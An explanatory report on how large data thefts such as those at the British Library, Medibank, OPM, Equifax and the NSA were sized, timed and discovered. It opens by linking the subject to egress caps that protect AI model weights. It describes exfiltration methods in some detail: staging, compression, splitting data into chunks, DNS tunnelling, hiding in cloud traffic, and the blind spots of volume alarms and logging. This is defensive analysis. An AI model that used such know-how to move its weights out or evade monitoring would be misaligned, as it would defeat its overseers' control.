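# Large data thefts on record: how much was taken, how long it took and how it was discovered

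## How a data theft is sized, timed and discovered

In a bulk data theft, someone copies a large part of an organisation's files without authorisation and moves the copy to a place the organisation does not control. This removal, which security specialists call exfiltration, usually happens over the internet, though insiders have also carried data out on storage devices and on paper. Well-known victims include the film studio Sony Pictures, the credit bureau Equifax and the US Office of Personnel Management, which keeps files on federal employees. Some thefts are documented in sworn testimony and server logs, but for others the only figure in circulation for the amount taken came from the thief.

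After the Sony theft, while people were still arguing over who had done it, a commentator for the security company Fortra in effect asked security experts whether terabytes could leave an organisation without anyone noticing. (A terabyte, or TB, is a thousand gigabytes, GB.) The consensus was that the vast majority of companies had nothing in place to show them unusual traffic, even on an enormous scale. One expert, asked how a remote intruder might take 100 TB, replied, "Start transfer. Wait." These are the opinions of unnamed experts, so the documented cases are better evidence.

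People who protect AI models care how data thefts are sized, timed and discovered because a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are very large files that a thief would have to move. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing text, gives the reasoning for a cap on egress, the traffic that leaves a network: if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB that way. The AI company Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to limit the rate of outbound traffic from the systems that hold its weights, so that it could detect a theft from unusual bandwidth use.

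### From break-in to discovery

A theft over a network usually has five stages: access, search, staging, transfer and discovery. *Learning Lessons from the Cyber-Attack* (2024), the British Library's review of an attack by the ransomware gang Rhysida, gives times for most of these stages. Ransomware gangs encrypt a victim's files and demand payment, and many copy the files first so they can also threaten to publish them.

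Intruders often get in by using somebody's password. The Library's investigators traced the first sign of an outsider to 23:29 on Wednesday 25 October 2023, on a server that let contractors and administrators log in remotely without a second proof of identity. They thought stolen credentials were the most likely explanation, but the gang had destroyed too much for them to be sure. By 23:32 the intruder was moving around the network. The Library's monitoring system blocked the activity at 00:21, and an alert reached the IT security manager at 01:15. Staff ran a vulnerability scan and read the activity logs but found nothing obviously malicious. They reset the password and unblocked the account later that day.

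Next the intruder has to find data worth taking. At the Library, the gang copied whole sections of the finance, technology and personnel drives. These made up about 60% of the stolen content. Most of the rest came from searching for files and folders with words such as "passport" or "confidential" in their names. The gang also used the Library's own administration tools to make backup copies of 22 databases.

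Staging means gathering the stolen data inside the victim's network before sending it out. According to *Data Staged*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' techniques, one reason to stage is that a single collection point needs fewer connections to the thief's server and so attracts less attention. According to Fortra, the thieves who took card numbers from the retailer Target set up a password-protected folder on Target's own network for staging. Thieves commonly compress and encrypt the collected data as well. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Archive Collected Data* (2020), compression leaves less to send, and encryption hides the content from anyone who inspects the traffic.

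The intruder then transfers the data out, most simply through the connection already used to control the compromised machines. Another route is an ordinary web service such as cloud storage, which MITRE ATT&CK describes as good cover because computers in the victim's network probably already connect to it. A thief inside a cloud platform can copy data to another account on the same platform, so the data may never cross the victim's own internet connection. Data can also be copied to a USB drive, which creates no outbound network traffic.

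Thieves need a route that suits the amount of data they are taking. Home Depot's intruders sent out card numbers in DNS requests, the tiny lookups that turn a web address into a number. Fortra's commentator thought a terabyte sent that way would be slow and "mind-blowingly noisy". Thieves can also cut the data into small pieces to evade an alarm that checks transfers one at a time, though this doesn't reduce the total sent that day. MITRE ATT&CK's *Data Transfer Size Limits* (2017) gives the example of APT28, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence, which has split its archives into chunks of less than 1 MB. A terabyte would need more than a million such chunks.

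Attackers took 440 GB of data from the British Library at 1.30am on Saturday 28 October. The library discovered the breach at 7.35am, when a member of its technology team could not get onto the network.

### Dwell time and transfer window

Two durations appear in accounts of data thefts, and they are easy to confuse. Dwell time is the time from the intruder's first access to discovery. The transfer window is the period when data was leaving, and it is usually much shorter. Dividing the volume of data stolen by the dwell time makes a theft look slower, and so stealthier, than it was.

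The Library's dwell time was about 56 hours according to the timestamps in the review, although the review also describes it as "at least three days". The transfer window probably lasted hours, but outsiders can't calculate it exactly because the review gives only one time for the traffic and no end point.

The Australian Information Commissioner's *Concise Statement* (2024), a court filing by the country's privacy regulator, alleges that an intruder first tried a stolen administrator's password on a server at Medibank, a large Australian health insurer, on 12 August 2022. About 520 GB left between roughly 25 August and 13 October, and Medibank did not know that customer data had been taken until at least 16 October. These dates give a dwell time of 65 days and a transfer window of at most 49 days. The transfer itself may have been shorter, because the Commissioner gives only the outer dates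 of a period in which the intruder was both exploring systems and removing data.

### Volume and average rate

A volume and a transfer window together give an average rate, in megabits per second (Mbit/s):

average rate = volume in GB × 8,000 ÷ transfer window in seconds

The 8,000 converts gigabytes to megabits, since a gigabyte is 1,000 megabytes and a byte is 8 bits. Organisations state volumes in bytes and line speeds in bits, so comparing the two without converting gives a result that is wrong by a factor of eight.

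An intruder who can stay in a network long enough can keep even a large theft to a small share of its traffic. Moving 1 TB out in a day requires an average of about 93 Mbit/s, less than a tenth of what a one-gigabit office line can carry. Over 30 days, it requires about 3.1 Mbit/s, in the range of a single high-definition video call.

The Medibank theft averaged only about 1 Mbit/s over the full 49 days. But according to the Australian Information Commissioner, the analyst who spotted it noticed "a series of suspicious volumes" leaving the network, which suggests bursts. If the thief had sent the 520 GB in ten one-hour sessions, each would have run at about 116 Mbit/s, and the 49-day average would have been the same. The traffic must have run at least as fast as the average at some point, and it may have run a hundred times faster. Thieves also have a reason to bunch their traffic, since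 a transfer timed for busy hours can blend in with normal activity.

The British Library theft, by contrast, was fast, and it took place in the middle of the night at a weekend. If the 440 GB began to leave at 1:30am and had all gone by 7:35am, the average transfer rate was at least 160 Mbit/s.

The measured size of a theft depends on whether the files were compressed before they were sent. Documents and databases often shrink considerably, while photographs and video hardly shrink. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* notes that model weights are generally harder to compress than text. The Library put the stolen files at about 600 GB, compared with 440 GB of traffic, and treats the two figures as describing the same theft. Compression by about a quarter would explain the gap, but the review gives no explanation, and some files may have left at another time. Either figure can be reported as the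 amount stolen, but only the traffic figure should be used in the rate formula.

Units make a smaller difference. Disk makers define a terabyte as 10¹² bytes, while some software uses the same word for 2⁴⁰ bytes, about 10% more. For gigabytes the difference is about 7%. In the worked example, switching to the binary terabyte raises the one-day rate from 93 to 102 Mbit/s. That change is small compared with most of the other uncertainties, and far too small to explain the difference between 440 GB and 600 GB.

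Where a figure comes from matters more than its units. A measured volume comes from logs, seized copies or forensic work, like the Library's 440 GB. A claimed volume is the thief's own unconfirmed statement. A published volume is the amount the thief later released, as counted by other people. It sets a lower bound on what the thief took, since thieves can hold data back. But people usually count it after unpacking the archives, so it can exceed the traffic that left the victim's network. Reported figures for the same theft can differ widely. For Sony, Fortra found estimates from 11 TB to 100 TB or more.

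### How thefts come to light

Victims learn of thefts by five main routes.

1. An alarm on volume. Outbound-volume monitoring measures how much data leaves a network and raises an alarm when the amount is unusual. Neither the Library nor Medibank is an example of it working in time. Jisc, which provides the Library's internet access, identified the 440 GB only after the Library had told it of the attack. Medibank's analyst worked for an outside firm that was already investigating, and by then the alleged transfers had been over for three days.
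2. An alarm on destination or content. This is traffic inspection: a device or an analyst looks at where the data is going or what is in it, whatever the amount. Encryption defeats a check on content, and a popular web service makes an unremarkable destination. Fortra's commentator described thieves who disguised stolen data as video files and uploaded it to media-sharing sites, where a large upload looks normal.
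3. An alarm on the machine. Software on computers and servers watches for suspicious programs and logins. Medibank's produced alerts on about 24 and 25 August, at the very start of the alleged transfers, and nobody followed them up properly. Sometimes the alarm has nothing to do with security. InfoTrax, a Utah company that ran web portals for direct-sales firms, had an intruder for almost two years, according to the US Federal Trade Commission, or FTC. It found out in March 2016 because the intruder had built an archive so big that a server's disk ran out of space. Even then, the intruder went on taking data for a few more weeks.
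4. A tip from outside. Police, a security researcher, a bank that sees fraud on its customers' cards or another company may notice first.
5. The thief's own announcement. This can be a ransom note, a sample of the data or a public release. Medibank's thief made contact on 19 October, three days after the analyst's finding. At the Library, the encryption attack itself served as the announcement.

According to the cybersecurity firm Mandiant's annual *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), victims found the first evidence of any malicious activity themselves in 52% of the cases it investigated during 2025, an outside party told them in 34%, and the attacker told them in 14%. An organisation can know that it has an intruder long before it knows that data has been taken. Medibank's security team, for example, responded to a serious automated alert on 11 October, five days before anyone there knew of the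 stolen data. The later date matters for judging whether large amounts of data left unnoticed, but many accounts give only the earlier one.

### What each kind of record can establish

A legislative or public inquiry can usually demand documents and question witnesses, sometimes under oath. It is the best source on which alarms existed, who received them and what those people did next. Its findings come late, often years after the theft, and it cannot recover logs that nobody kept.

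Prosecutors may hold the stolen copy, which lets them count the data directly. But an indictment is only an allegation until there is a guilty plea or a verdict, and prosecutors need to prove only the offence, so the total volume and the state of the victim's monitoring may never come up. Regulators' court papers have similar limits. The Australian Information Commissioner gives precise dates because they support a claim for penalties, but one side's lawyers wrote the document and parts of it are blacked out. The FTC's account of InfoTrax comes from a complaint that led to a proposed settlement, so it was never tested at trial.

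Forensic reports draw most directly on evidence from the breached machines, but they are limited by what the intruder wiped or the victim never recorded. The Rhysida gang habitually deletes logs, and the British Library doubts that anyone will ever establish exactly when the gang got in. Logs can also expire before an intrusion is discovered. Mandiant says 90 days is a standard period for keeping them, while intrusions using the stealthy BRICKSTORM malware lasted 393 days on average. The victim also normally pays for the report and decides how much of it to publish.

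The earliest record of a theft is often the company's own statement, and companies have reasons to play thefts down. A company that kept no records of outbound traffic can truthfully say, "We have no evidence that data left our network." Mandiant also warns that an organisation with gaps in its logs may have to assume the worst case and disclose that, so even an honest official figure can be too high.

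A thief's claim is the weakest of these records, though for some cases it is the only one. A sample proves only that the thief has the data in it, not how much was taken in total, which an extortionist has a reason to exaggerate. If the thief publishes the stolen files, other people can count them, but the files rarely show how many days the transfer took. The thief also usually can't know whether anyone at the victim noticed the transfer.

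## Government inquiries into the OPM and Equifax breaches

In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) discovered that intruders had copied background-investigation data on more than 20 million people. In 2017 intruders took personal details of about 145 million Americans from the credit bureau Equifax. Republican staff of the House of Representatives' oversight committee investigated both thefts. The OPM inquiry took a year and led to the committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), and the Equifax inquiry took 14 months. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, also investigated the Equifax theft and reported its findings in *Data Protection* (2018).

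Inquiries like these can check witness testimony against logs, which record when each account logged in, what commands it ran and when, and which outside addresses a machine contacted and when. If the logs survive, investigators can reconstruct a theft command by command and work out whose records the thieves took.

The House Oversight Committee's Equifax investigation drew on over 122,000 pages of documents, transcribed interviews with three former Equifax IT employees, and meetings with Mandiant, Equifax's forensic consultant, according to *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018). GAO read the consultant's forensic findings, interviewed company officials and visited the data centre in Alpharetta, Georgia. But it didn't independently verify Equifax's security controls, and it attributes much of its account to Equifax officials.

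The security news site Krebs on Security (2016) described the House Oversight Committee's 241-page report on OPM as perhaps the most exhaustive account of the breach and its timeline. One party's staff wrote the report, and the published copy has redactions. Party politics probably affected how it assigned blame more than the dates it gives.

### Four thefts at OPM

The House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* gives these dates for the OPM breach. An intruder had access to OPM's network by July 2012, though investigators learned this only from malware found in 2015. The next traces are from November 2013 and are connected with the theft of technical documents. Activity in December 2013 was connected with the later theft of background investigations and personnel records, but OPM didn't identify it until April 2015.

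In March 2014 OPM learned of a breach that a third party had identified. It then monitored the intruder for about two months before forcing it out. Waiting can be justified, because removing one foothold too early may alert the intruder to use another, but during the monitoring the intruder took documents about the systems that held the background investigations. A witness who worked on the response said such material "gives them more familiarity with how the systems are architected" and thought some of the documents might also contain account names and machine names. A set of manuals and diagrams is probably tiny compared with a database of millions of people, so this may have been the smallest of the thefts by volume, but it may also have been one of the most useful to a later intruder.

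OPM expelled the intruder it had been monitoring on 27 May 2014, as planned. It didn't know that someone had got in on 7 May with OPM credentials belonging to a background-investigation contractor, and that access survived the expulsion. According to Federal News Network, the committee thought that a group called Axiom was probably behind the breach OPM discovered in March 2014, and that Deep Panda was probably behind the ones it discovered in April 2015. Security researchers link both groups to China. The committee based these attributions on malware and on methods that resembled those used in other attacks publicly linked to the same groups.

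In June 2014 the intruder used its second foothold to open a remote desktop session to sensitive servers used for background investigations, and it probably first reached OPM's mainframe that month. It took the background-investigation data in July and August. The intruder then moved through OPM's network to a Department of the Interior data centre that held OPM's personnel records, and took those records in December. It appears to have taken fingerprint data on or around 26 March 2015.

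| What left | When it left | When OPM acknowledged it or declared a major incident |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documents about the background-investigation systems | Spring 2014 | July 2014, after press reports |
| Background investigations | July to August 2014 | 20 May 2015 |
| Personnel records | December 2014 | 23 April 2015 |
| Fingerprints | Around 26 March 2015 | No separate date in the chronology |

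When OPM acknowledged the first theft, it said that no personally identifiable information had been taken, and it did not say that the stolen material related to the background-investigation systems. That same summer, an intruder it had missed was copying the background investigations.

### How OPM found the intruder

On 15 April 2015 OPM told US-CERT, the federal government's computer emergency team, about suspicious network traffic related to the domain opmsecurity.org. A contractor for OPM's IT security operations group had alerted the agency. The domain looked like one OPM might own, but someone had registered it in April 2014 as Steve Rogers, the real name of the comic-book hero Captain America.

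The House Oversight Committee reports that the last "beaconing" to the domain was in March. Beaconing is the regular contact that malware on a compromised machine makes with its operator's server, usually to ask for instructions. The messages can be very short, so they are unlikely to trigger an alarm based on traffic volume, but an analyst who checks where traffic is going can spot them. The destination of the traffic led to the discovery, and the committee's chronology doesn't link any step of the discovery to the amount of data leaving. By then, the beaconing and all the known transfers had ended. The fingerprints had been taken about 20 days earlier, the personnel records about four months earlier and the background investigations at least seven months earlier.

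The dwell time at OPM was 343 days, counting from the second foothold. Counting from the first known access in July 2012, it was about 33 months, but that period includes the expulsion of May 2014 and probably combines two groups. Both figures measure how long intruders had access, not how long they spent transferring data. They took the background investigation records during two calendar months and the personnel records during one. Only an approximate date is known for the theft of the fingerprints.

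OPM also needed time to work out what the suspicious traffic meant. On 22 April, a week after the alert, its chief information officer was still discussing the spring 2014 documents in public testimony to the committee, and suggested that OPM's "antiquated technologies" might have helped it a little in that case because the attackers were used to more modern systems. The next day, OPM determined that the theft of personnel records was a major incident. It reached the same conclusion about the background investigations on 20 May, 35 days after the alert. The public learned about the 4.2 million personnel records on 4 June and about the background investigations on 9 July.

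### Why nobody knows the full loss at OPM

Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) quotes the committee's finding that, because of OPM's security gaps and inadequate logging, nobody will ever be able to say for certain which "documents" the intruders took. The scope of this finding is somewhat unclear, because the committee's chronology uses "documents" for the technical material taken in spring 2014 and "data" or "records" for the later thefts. Nextgov interprets the problem more broadly, saying the first traces date from so long ago that nobody can tell what else might have been taken besides 21.5 million background-check records.

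If investigators know that an intruder copied a database table, they can count the people in it years later, even if nobody logged the traffic, because the original is still there. They can't use the table to determine how many bytes crossed the network, because the intruder may have left out some columns, compressed the files or copied the table twice. This is probably one reason why the committee's chronology includes the number of people affected for two of the four thefts but no figure in gigabytes for any of them.

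The number of victims doesn't narrow the volume down much either, because a background-investigation record could be a few pages of typed answers or a thick file with scanned attachments. At 10 kilobytes each, 21.5 million records would come to 215 GB, and at 1 megabyte each, 21.5 TB. Spread evenly over July and August 2014, the smaller amount would need an average of about 0.3 Mbit/s and the larger about 32 Mbit/s. The first would be hard to pick out on almost any agency's connection, while the second might be visible on a modest one. These figures are illustrations, not estimates of what happened.

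### What the Equifax logs recorded

Equifax had much better records. The attackers left the logs intact on the systems they entered, and according to GAO those logs held the commands they issued throughout the attack. Equifax used the logs to reconstruct what the attackers did, in order, and determine which data they had compromised.

The attackers got in through a flaw in Apache Struts, software that Equifax used for the website where consumers dispute errors in their credit reports. US-CERT published a warning about the flaw on 8 March 2017. Equifax circulated it, but the mailing list was out of date and the people who needed to install the fix never received it. A network scan a week later missed the vulnerable server. Outsiders had already found it on 10 March by scanning Equifax's systems, and had confirmed that they could run commands on it, but they took no data at that stage.

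The theft began on 13 May, in what GAO calls a separate incident. The attackers used the dispute website to send queries to the databases behind it. They found a store of personal information that also contained unencrypted usernames and passwords, which they used to get into dozens of databases unrelated to consumer disputes. They ran about 9,000 queries, of which 265, or about 3%, returned personal data, according to the House committee's full report. Many of the others must have been exploratory, since an intruder new to a database has to find out what tables it contains and what the columns mean.

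Equifax put no limit on how often someone could query its databases. Company officials told GAO that the attackers' 9,000 queries were far more than normal operations would need. An alarm on the number of queries could therefore have detected the attack inside the network, before any data reached the internet connection. Unlike a check on outbound traffic, it wouldn't have depended on how the attackers packed the files.

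The Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Wu Zhiyong* (2020), an indictment charging four members of China's People's Liberation Army with the theft, gives more detail on how the data was packed. Its claims are allegations, not an inquiry's findings, but they describe individual downloads. It alleges that the attackers saved the results of their queries in temporary files, compressed them, divided the large ones, fetched the pieces with ordinary web commands and then deleted the archives from Equifax's network. It also alleges that they routed their traffic through about 34 servers in nearly 20 countries and set at least one of those servers to wipe its own logs every day. The routing and wiping would have made it harder to trace where the data went, but did not affect Equifax's own logs of the attackers' requests.

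According to the Department of Justice, on about 10 July an attacker made an archive of 49 directories, split it into 600 MB segments and downloaded them to a server in the Netherlands. The segment size is the only figure in bytes in the official accounts of the Equifax theft. The indictment doesn't give the number of segments, so the total size of the archive can't be calculated.

GAO describes the same attackers as removing data "in small increments", but if the indictment is right, the increments were segments of 600 MB. A segment that size is hundreds of times larger than the pieces of under 1 MB that APT28 has used, and would take 48 seconds to download at 100 Mbit/s. It would avoid an alarm on single transfers only if the threshold were above 600 MB, but splitting the data does reduce how much must be downloaded again after a failure.

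### Seventy-six days

GAO puts the length of the Equifax attack at about 76 days, from 13 May to its discovery on 29 July. Equifax officials told GAO that the attackers began extracting sensitive information on 13 May, but the Department of Justice describes a less steady extraction. An attacker looked up the names of tables and columns that day and sampled a few records. Several weeks of reconnaissance followed, with small-scale reviews of database records. The archive downloads that the department dates specifically took place on 6 and 10 July, and further queries and downloads continued until about 30 July.

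An indictment lists examples, so prosecutors may have left out large downloads in May and June. Still, 76 days is best treated as the dwell time and as an upper limit on the transfer window. The attackers may have taken a large part of the data in July. If the people who tested the server in March were the same people who returned in May, the dwell time was more than four months.

### The expired certificate

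Equifax owned a device that could have detected this traffic. Most web traffic is encrypted, so equipment on the route can show which computers are communicating and how much data they send, but not the contents. An inspection device has to decrypt the traffic, examine it and let it continue. To do this, it needs a digital certificate, an electronic token that authenticates a server and expires on a set date.

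The certificate on Equifax's inspection device had expired, so the device let encrypted traffic through without being able to read it. The attackers used existing encrypted connections between the dispute website and other systems, and they took the data out over HTTPS, so neither their commands nor their downloads were inspected. The fault may have lasted so long because nothing broke for customers or staff. If Equifax had set the device to block traffic it couldn't read, the website would probably have failed the day the certificate expired and somebody would have fixed the certificate within hours.

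On 29 July 2017 a network administrator found the problem during routine equipment checks and installed a new certificate. Inspection resumed, and the administrator recognised signs of an intrusion, including system commands running in ways that didn't fit normal operations. Equifax blocked several of the internet addresses involved. Suspicious activity continued on 30 July, and Equifax took the dispute website offline. The Department of Justice alleges that one of the defendants connected to an Equifax server through a machine in Singapore on about that date, which fits the company's account. Equifax's chief executive heard of the attack on 31 July, and the FBI on 2 August.

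The certificate change was close to a natural experiment, because the attackers were active before and after it and it was the main thing Equifax altered. They had operated for 76 days with inspection off, and staff spotted them the same day it was turned on. This is strong evidence that the attackers' encryption hid them only because Equifax's decryption wasn't running. It doesn't establish that a working device would have caught them on 13 May, since their first steps were fewer and less conspicuous than the traffic of late July, and an administrator who has just repaired a device is likely to check its output with unusual care.

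GAO blames the expired certificate and the lack of barriers between databases for Equifax's failure to notice large amounts of data leaving its network. A monitor that counted outbound bytes would have worked despite the expired certificate, but GAO's explanation does not mention an outbound-volume alarm, either as something that failed or as something Equifax should have had.

### Where the Equifax accounts differ

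The official accounts of the Equifax breach disagree on how many databases the attackers reached. The House committee counts 48, while Dark Reading's *GAO Says Equifax Missed Flaws, Intrusion in Massive Breach* (2018) gives GAO's count as 51. According to GAO, the attackers started with the three databases that belonged to the dispute website and used stolen passwords to reach "an additional 48 unrelated databases", so the committee's figure almost certainly leaves out the first three.

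The inquiries disagree on how long the certificate had been expired. GAO reports that it expired about 10 months before the breach began in May 2017, while the House committee gives a figure of 19 months. The committee may have counted up to the day Equifax renewed the certificate, which would include the two and a half months of the theft. That would explain part of the difference but leave about six and a half months unexplained. GAO got its number from company officials, who may have misremembered or been thinking of a different certificate.

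The discrepancy makes little difference to understanding the theft, because under either figure the device could not inspect encrypted traffic throughout the theft. It matters more for judging Equifax's management, since missing a fault for a year and a half is worse than missing it for ten months.

It is also a reason to be careful with official reports in general. Two bodies with access to the same company published within four months of each other, and their figures for something as simple as an expiry date differed by a factor of almost two. Both reports are still far better sources than a press release, but a reader who wants to rely on a single number from either should check who supplied it.

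### Counting people and counting bytes

Investigators of the OPM and Equifax thefts focused on counting the people affected, with good reason, since organisations have to notify them. The Department of Justice breaks the Equifax total down by type of data: names, birth dates and social security numbers for 145 million Americans, driver's licence numbers for at least 10 million, and credit card numbers and other details for about 200,000. Readers can only guess how much data was transferred.

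The guess for Equifax is narrower than for OPM. A name, address, birth date and social security number take up perhaps 100 bytes as plain text, and a generous allowance for extra fields might bring that to 1,000. For 145.5 million people, the total is between about 15 GB and 146 GB before compression. Sending that much in a single day would require an average rate of between 1.3 and 13.5 Mbit/s, or less with compression. The dispute website also held documents that consumers had uploaded, and scans are much larger than text, so the real total could be higher if the attackers took many of those. Still, one of the largest thefts of personal records in US history may have involved too little data to trigger an alarm based on traffic volume.

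In both breaches, the traffic that the intruders used to control machines exposed them. At OPM, the clue was contact with a domain that the agency didn't own, and at Equifax, it was commands that didn't belong on a website for credit disputes. These clues were in the destination or content of the traffic, and would have been there even if the intruders had stolen only a tenth as much.

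## Leaks by insiders on classified networks

The intruders at OPM and Equifax had to send their data out over network connections that somebody could have monitored. The US government keeps its classified networks separate from the internet, however, so an insider usually copies files onto a disc or drive, or prints them, and carries them out of the building. The insider may well send the files over the internet later, but from a laptop somewhere else, so a monitor on the employer's outbound traffic would not record the transfer.

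The earlier steps do leave traces. Computers can log searches, downloads, disc writes and print jobs, and colleagues can see a person's screen. An employer's chance of catching an insider depends largely on whether anyone keeps and checks those records.

Five US cases since 2010 have left detailed public records. Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave military and diplomatic records to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents. Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), gave surveillance documents to journalists. Harold Martin, a contractor at several agencies, hoarded secret material at home. Joshua Schulte, who worked for the CIA, took the hacking tools that WikiLeaks published as Vault 7. Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted intelligence on the chat platform Discord.

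| Person | Amount | Period of copying | How it left | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manning | More than 720,000 records | December 2009 to May 2010 | Rewritable CDs | A man she had confided in reported her |
| Snowden | About 1.5 million documents, by official estimate | July 2012 to spring 2013 | Removable media | Newspaper stories |
| Martin | 50 TB on seized devices, plus six boxes of paper | Late 1990s to 2016 | Paper and digital copies | Reportedly, his own messages to outside researchers |
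| Schulte | 180 GB to 34 TB | Spring 2016 | Probably removable media | WikiLeaks' announcement |
| Teixeira | More than 40 images, plus typed text | February 2022 to early 2023 | Retyped text, then paper | The images spread online |

No alarm on data volume exposed any of the five leakers. This partly reflects which cases become public. Three were exposed because the material was published, whereas a leaker who quietly passes files to a foreign intelligence service leaves nothing for the public to find. One caught by monitoring on the first day may leave too little for anyone to write a long report about.

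### Manning's discs

Manning's job included downloading field reports and plotting them on maps, so large downloads were routine. According to the U.S. Army's *Charge Sheet* (2011), she took more than 380,000 records from a database on the Iraq war between about 31 December 2009 and 5 January 2010, and more than 90,000 from one on the Afghan war by 8 January. She took about 700 records on Guantanamo detainees on 8 March, and more than 250,000 State Department cables between 28 March and 4 May. A military judge later convicted her on five counts of stealing government property.

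The U.S. Army Court of Criminal Appeals' *United States v. Manning* describes how Manning removed the war reports. She copied them to a CD in the secure facility, took the disc to her quarters, and moved the contents to her own laptop and then to a memory card. In January 2010 she went on leave to Maryland and uploaded them to WikiLeaks from there. All 470,000 reports may have fit on one standard 700 MB disc. They would then have averaged no more than about 1,500 bytes each, which is plausible for short, compressed text.

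To download the cables, she added a program called Wget to her work computer, against the rules. Wget fetches long lists of files automatically in the background. It bypassed the State Department's web portal and contacted the server directly, so she didn't have to click through the cables one at a time.

The discs attracted no attention because everybody used them. A witness at Manning's trial said the unit's products were often too big to email, so soldiers carried them by hand on CDs and didn't always mark the classified ones, according to a transcript provided by the Freedom of the Press Foundation (2013). Manning told the hacker Adrian Lamo in an online chat that she would bring in a rewritable disc with a label like "Lady Gaga", erase the music and write compressed files in its place. "No-one ever suspected a thing," she wrote. This is her own account, but it fits the testimony.

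Lamo reported her on 25 May 2010, almost five months after she first copied files. By then WikiLeaks had published a diplomatic cable, an Army intelligence report and a video of a helicopter attack, all from her. The Army could have learned from these publications that it had a leak, but they didn't lead it to her.

### What the Pentagon changed on its secret network

Manning took most of her material from SIPRNet, the Defense Department's secret-level network, which had between 400,000 and 500,000 users. In *Joint Statement for the Record* (2011), Takai, the department's chief information officer, and Ferguson, a senior intelligence official, gave Congress the department's account of what had gone wrong. Units in the field relied too heavily on removable media, the department had only a limited ability to detect unusual behaviour on classified networks, and large amounts of data had weak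 access controls or none.

The quickest remedy was to stop people writing to discs and drives. By March 2011 the department had disabled writing on all but about 12% of SIPRNet machines, mostly with security software that it could monitor centrally. On machines that still needed to write, the software was to report each write as it happened, which put the check at the point where data leaves. It was also to report every blocked attempt on the other machines. Some of the machines that could still write were kiosks that required two people to operate. If SIPRNet had roughly one machine per user, around 50,000 machines could still write.

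The State Department's cables also came from SIPRNet, according to the journalist Jared Serbu. In October 2011 President Obama ordered agencies with classified networks to set up programmes to detect insider threats, the White House announced. Pentagon officials told Congress that by early 2012 the military's cyber commands were monitoring SIPRNet use and could report "certain anomalous behaviors", in answers published by the Federation of American Scientists (2012). The officials thought that knowing about the monitoring would itself deter people.

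None of this would necessarily have singled out the searches by Manning, who was an intelligence analyst. Better access controls can keep a financial analyst out of intelligence files, but Takai and Ferguson conceded that an intelligence analyst will always need access to enormous amounts of data.

### How Snowden copied files at the NSA

Snowden was a systems administrator for the contractor Dell at an NSA site in Hawaii. The fullest official account is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), which took its staff two years. To avoid disturbing a possible prosecution, they didn't interview Snowden or any of his colleagues, and relied on intelligence officials who had read reports of interviews with those colleagues. The committee is openly hostile to Snowden, so its claims about his motives call for more caution than the technical details, which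 come largely from the NSA's forensic work.

Snowden began downloading in bulk on 12 July 2012. He used Wget, as Manning had two years earlier, and a similar tool called DownThemAll. NSA administrators already had both tools for legitimate work. He gave the tools lists of web addresses, sometimes writing short scripts to generate the lists. Later he used his administrator's privileges to search colleagues' personal network drives, and he got several colleagues to give him their credentials so he could reach files he couldn't open with his own.

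The NSA had alerts for abnormal network traffic, but his copying didn't set them off because his job included moving large amounts of data between servers. This is probably the most useful detail in the case for anyone designing a volume alarm, since the people best placed to steal large amounts of data are often those whose job is to move it.

At some point in 2012, another administrator did better than the alerts by noticing that Snowden's personal drive took up far more space than most and asking him what he was doing. Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his job, and the matter seems to have gone no further.

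The NSA also logged every action on its ordinary desktop workstations. In late August 2012 Snowden asked instead for a desktop that only ran a virtual computer hosted on a server, a setup the committee calls a loophole. After he moved to a new job in another building in spring 2013, he drove 20 minutes back to his old desk after hours to use this setup to remove documents. He flew to Hong Kong in May. His employer by then, Booz Allen Hamilton, reported him to the NSA on 5 June, the day the first newspaper story appeared.

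### Why 1.5 million is hard to prove

The House Intelligence Committee counts about 1.5 million documents that Snowden "removed" from two classified networks, although its press release (2016) calls the number an estimate. By August 2016, the press had published or referred to fewer than 1,500 of them, less than a tenth of one percent. Journalists held a great deal back, so the larger number could still be right, but almost all of it rests on reconstruction.

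Snowden first gathered files within the network and then copied them to removable media. Investigators can often reconstruct the gathering from the logs of servers and network drives. To prove that he took a particular file, they need the removable drive itself or a record of the file being written to it. Where they have neither, it is safest for a damage assessment to assume that he took everything he gathered. The number of files he gathered is then an upper estimate of the number he took, though it may be close to the truth, because he had little reason to collect files for months and leave most of them behind.

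Intelligence agencies sorted the 1.5 million documents in the Snowden case into three tiers by the strength of the evidence. Tier one held documents that had appeared in the media. Tier two held unpublished documents that, according to forensic analysis, Snowden would have collected along with the published ones. Tier three held the rest. By May 2016 the agencies were still assessing tier one and had no plan to assess the other two in full. The Defense Department reviewed all three tiers to establish the maximum possible damage.

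The total also depends on what investigators decide to count. It leaves out 374,000 blank documents that Snowden downloaded from an Army message system. Including them would raise the total by a quarter. They were copied because automatic copying takes whatever is at an address, even if it is blank.

### Fixes that came slowly

The House committee thought that three fairly simple measures would have greatly reduced how much Snowden took or stopped him: detecting the misuse of tools like Wget, disabling removable media for people who didn't need it, and requiring two people for transfers to a drive. The Pentagon had told Congress in March 2011 that it was already doing the last two on SIPRNet, but Snowden's documents came from other networks.

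After the leak, the NSA drew up a list of improvements called "Secure the Net", which included two-person control of transfers and fewer privileged users. Many of the improvements were unfinished in July 2014, and four were still unfinished in August 2016. That month, the Defense Department's inspector general found that the NSA had not fully installed the technology to oversee what privileged users did and had not effectively reduced their number.

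### Fifty terabytes in Martin's possession

In the month the inspector general reported, the FBI searched Harold Martin's home and car. According to a court filing by the U.S. Department of Justice (2016), agents seized dozens of computers and storage devices containing, "conservatively, fifty terabytes of information", along with six full bankers' boxes of paper. This is the largest byte figure in any of the five cases, but it measures everything on the devices, which could include Martin's own files, ordinary software and several copies of the same document. Techdirt noted at the time that the government was still going through the data.

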